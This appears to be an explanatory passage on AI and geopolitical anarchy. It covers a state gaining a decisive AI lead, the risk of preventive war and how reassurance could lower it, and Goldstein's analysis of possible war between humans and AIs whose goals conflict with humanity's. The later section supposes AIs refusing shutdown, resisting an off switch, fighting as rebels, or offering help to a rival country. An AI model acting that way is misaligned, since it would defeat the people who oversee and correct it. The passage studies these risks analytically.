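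### Ending anarchy by getting far ahead

A state that gained a large enough lead in AI might not need agreements, and could become Bostrom's singleton, the single highest authority described earlier. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1% to about 15%. If AI did something similar for the United States or China, that country's share might rise from about 15% to 95%. This would take about 20 years if its economy grew by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%, or about seven years if its economy doubled every year. Rivals would have that long to copy the technology, steal it or start a war. Assadi also thinks several countries might well take off at about the same time.

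A military lead could matter sooner. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way in every domain indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) stress that such an advantage may be impossible, since the leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept.

People who favour seeking such a lead argue that somebody will get it, and that a democracy would use it better than a dictatorship would. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that restricting China's supply of chips could produce a world in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful models. He thought these countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. A country with a secure lead could also slow down to make its systems safe without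 being overtaken. And if it became strong enough to enforce rules on everyone, it could end arms races that treaties have failed to stop.

The main criticism, which Katzke and Futerman also make, is that a rival might attack before the leader gained a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest add that fear of losing its independence could drive a government to attack even if such an advantage was impossible or the leading AI belonged to a private company. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Scholars disagree widely about how likely a preventive war would be.

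Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them. Expensive gestures wouldn't prove much, because an aggressive government would make them too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable. Public promises are also weak, because a country that dominated the world would have little reason to worry about its reputation. Even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change them or voters may replace them.

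Developers could instead give their AI systems a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty. The government could not use the systems for conquest if they reliably refused to help, but nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. Foreign governments would also need to know that there was no secret system without the rule, and that every later system would keep it. An AI that designed new materials or medicines might also make conquest easier without breaking the rule.

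Partial reassurance might still be enough, because rivals wouldn't be certain that they were in danger. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 40% chance that the United States would gain it if it is possible, and a 30% chance that the United States would then destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk of destruction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%. If a preventive war carried a 5% risk of the same outcome, China's leaders might prefer war. Reassurances that cut the last probability from 30% to 10% would reduce the overall risk to 2%, making waiting safer than war.

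If one state won, somebody would control the future in the sense of choosing it, perhaps for a very long time. Assadi points out that AI systems don't age or die and could preserve complicated goals without error, so a civilisation that relied on them to enforce its laws might keep the same values indefinitely. He would count this as humanity choosing its future as long as some group of humans had chosen the goals, though most people would have no say, including many in the winning country. A ruler today needs soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but *The Choice Transition* notes that AI could let a small group run a large country without relying on people it doesn't trust. The same would be true of a company that became more powerful than its government. If the winner couldn't control its own AI, no human would have made the choice.

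Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition will learn to steer the future together before anyone can seize control. They think this probably isn't feasible today but might become so as AI improves. For that to happen, tools for coordination would have to mature before tools for domination, which have richer and more determined buyers.

### Would AIs and humans face each other in anarchy?

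In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the same theory of bargaining to AIs and humans. He considers AIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. War would damage both sides, so each should prefer a deal, but Goldstein argues that they would be unusually likely to fail to reach one.

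Like the states in Fearon's account, humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war, and then no deal might satisfy both. Such disagreements are likely because humans and AIs have never fought a war, and an AI's test scores can't be converted into its chance of winning one. Some people might not even believe that AIs were agents they could bargain with.

Humans and AIs would also face a severe commitment problem. If AIs were improving quickly, humans would expect them to demand more later, and might attack while they still could. Some compromises would make this worse. An AI that accepted an off switch would give up its power to resist later demands, as would humans who allowed AIs to improve themselves.

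A war with AIs might also be harder to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities because both sides had cities to lose. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show it too. Familiar boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians, help each side expect restraint from the other. AIs might have no territory or civilians, so neither side would know what counted as restraint.

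For now, AI systems have an authority above them, because governments can order companies to shut them down. Goldstein's argument applies if AIs become able to refuse. They could fight without a government of their own, as rebels do in a civil war. To make war less likely, Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AIs and letting them take part in democratic politics. He also mentions giving them a territory, such as Antarctica.

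Most of these remedies would require human governments to agree with each other first. A country that limited its own AIs would worry about falling behind one that didn't, and AIs that disliked the terms in one country could offer their help to its rival.
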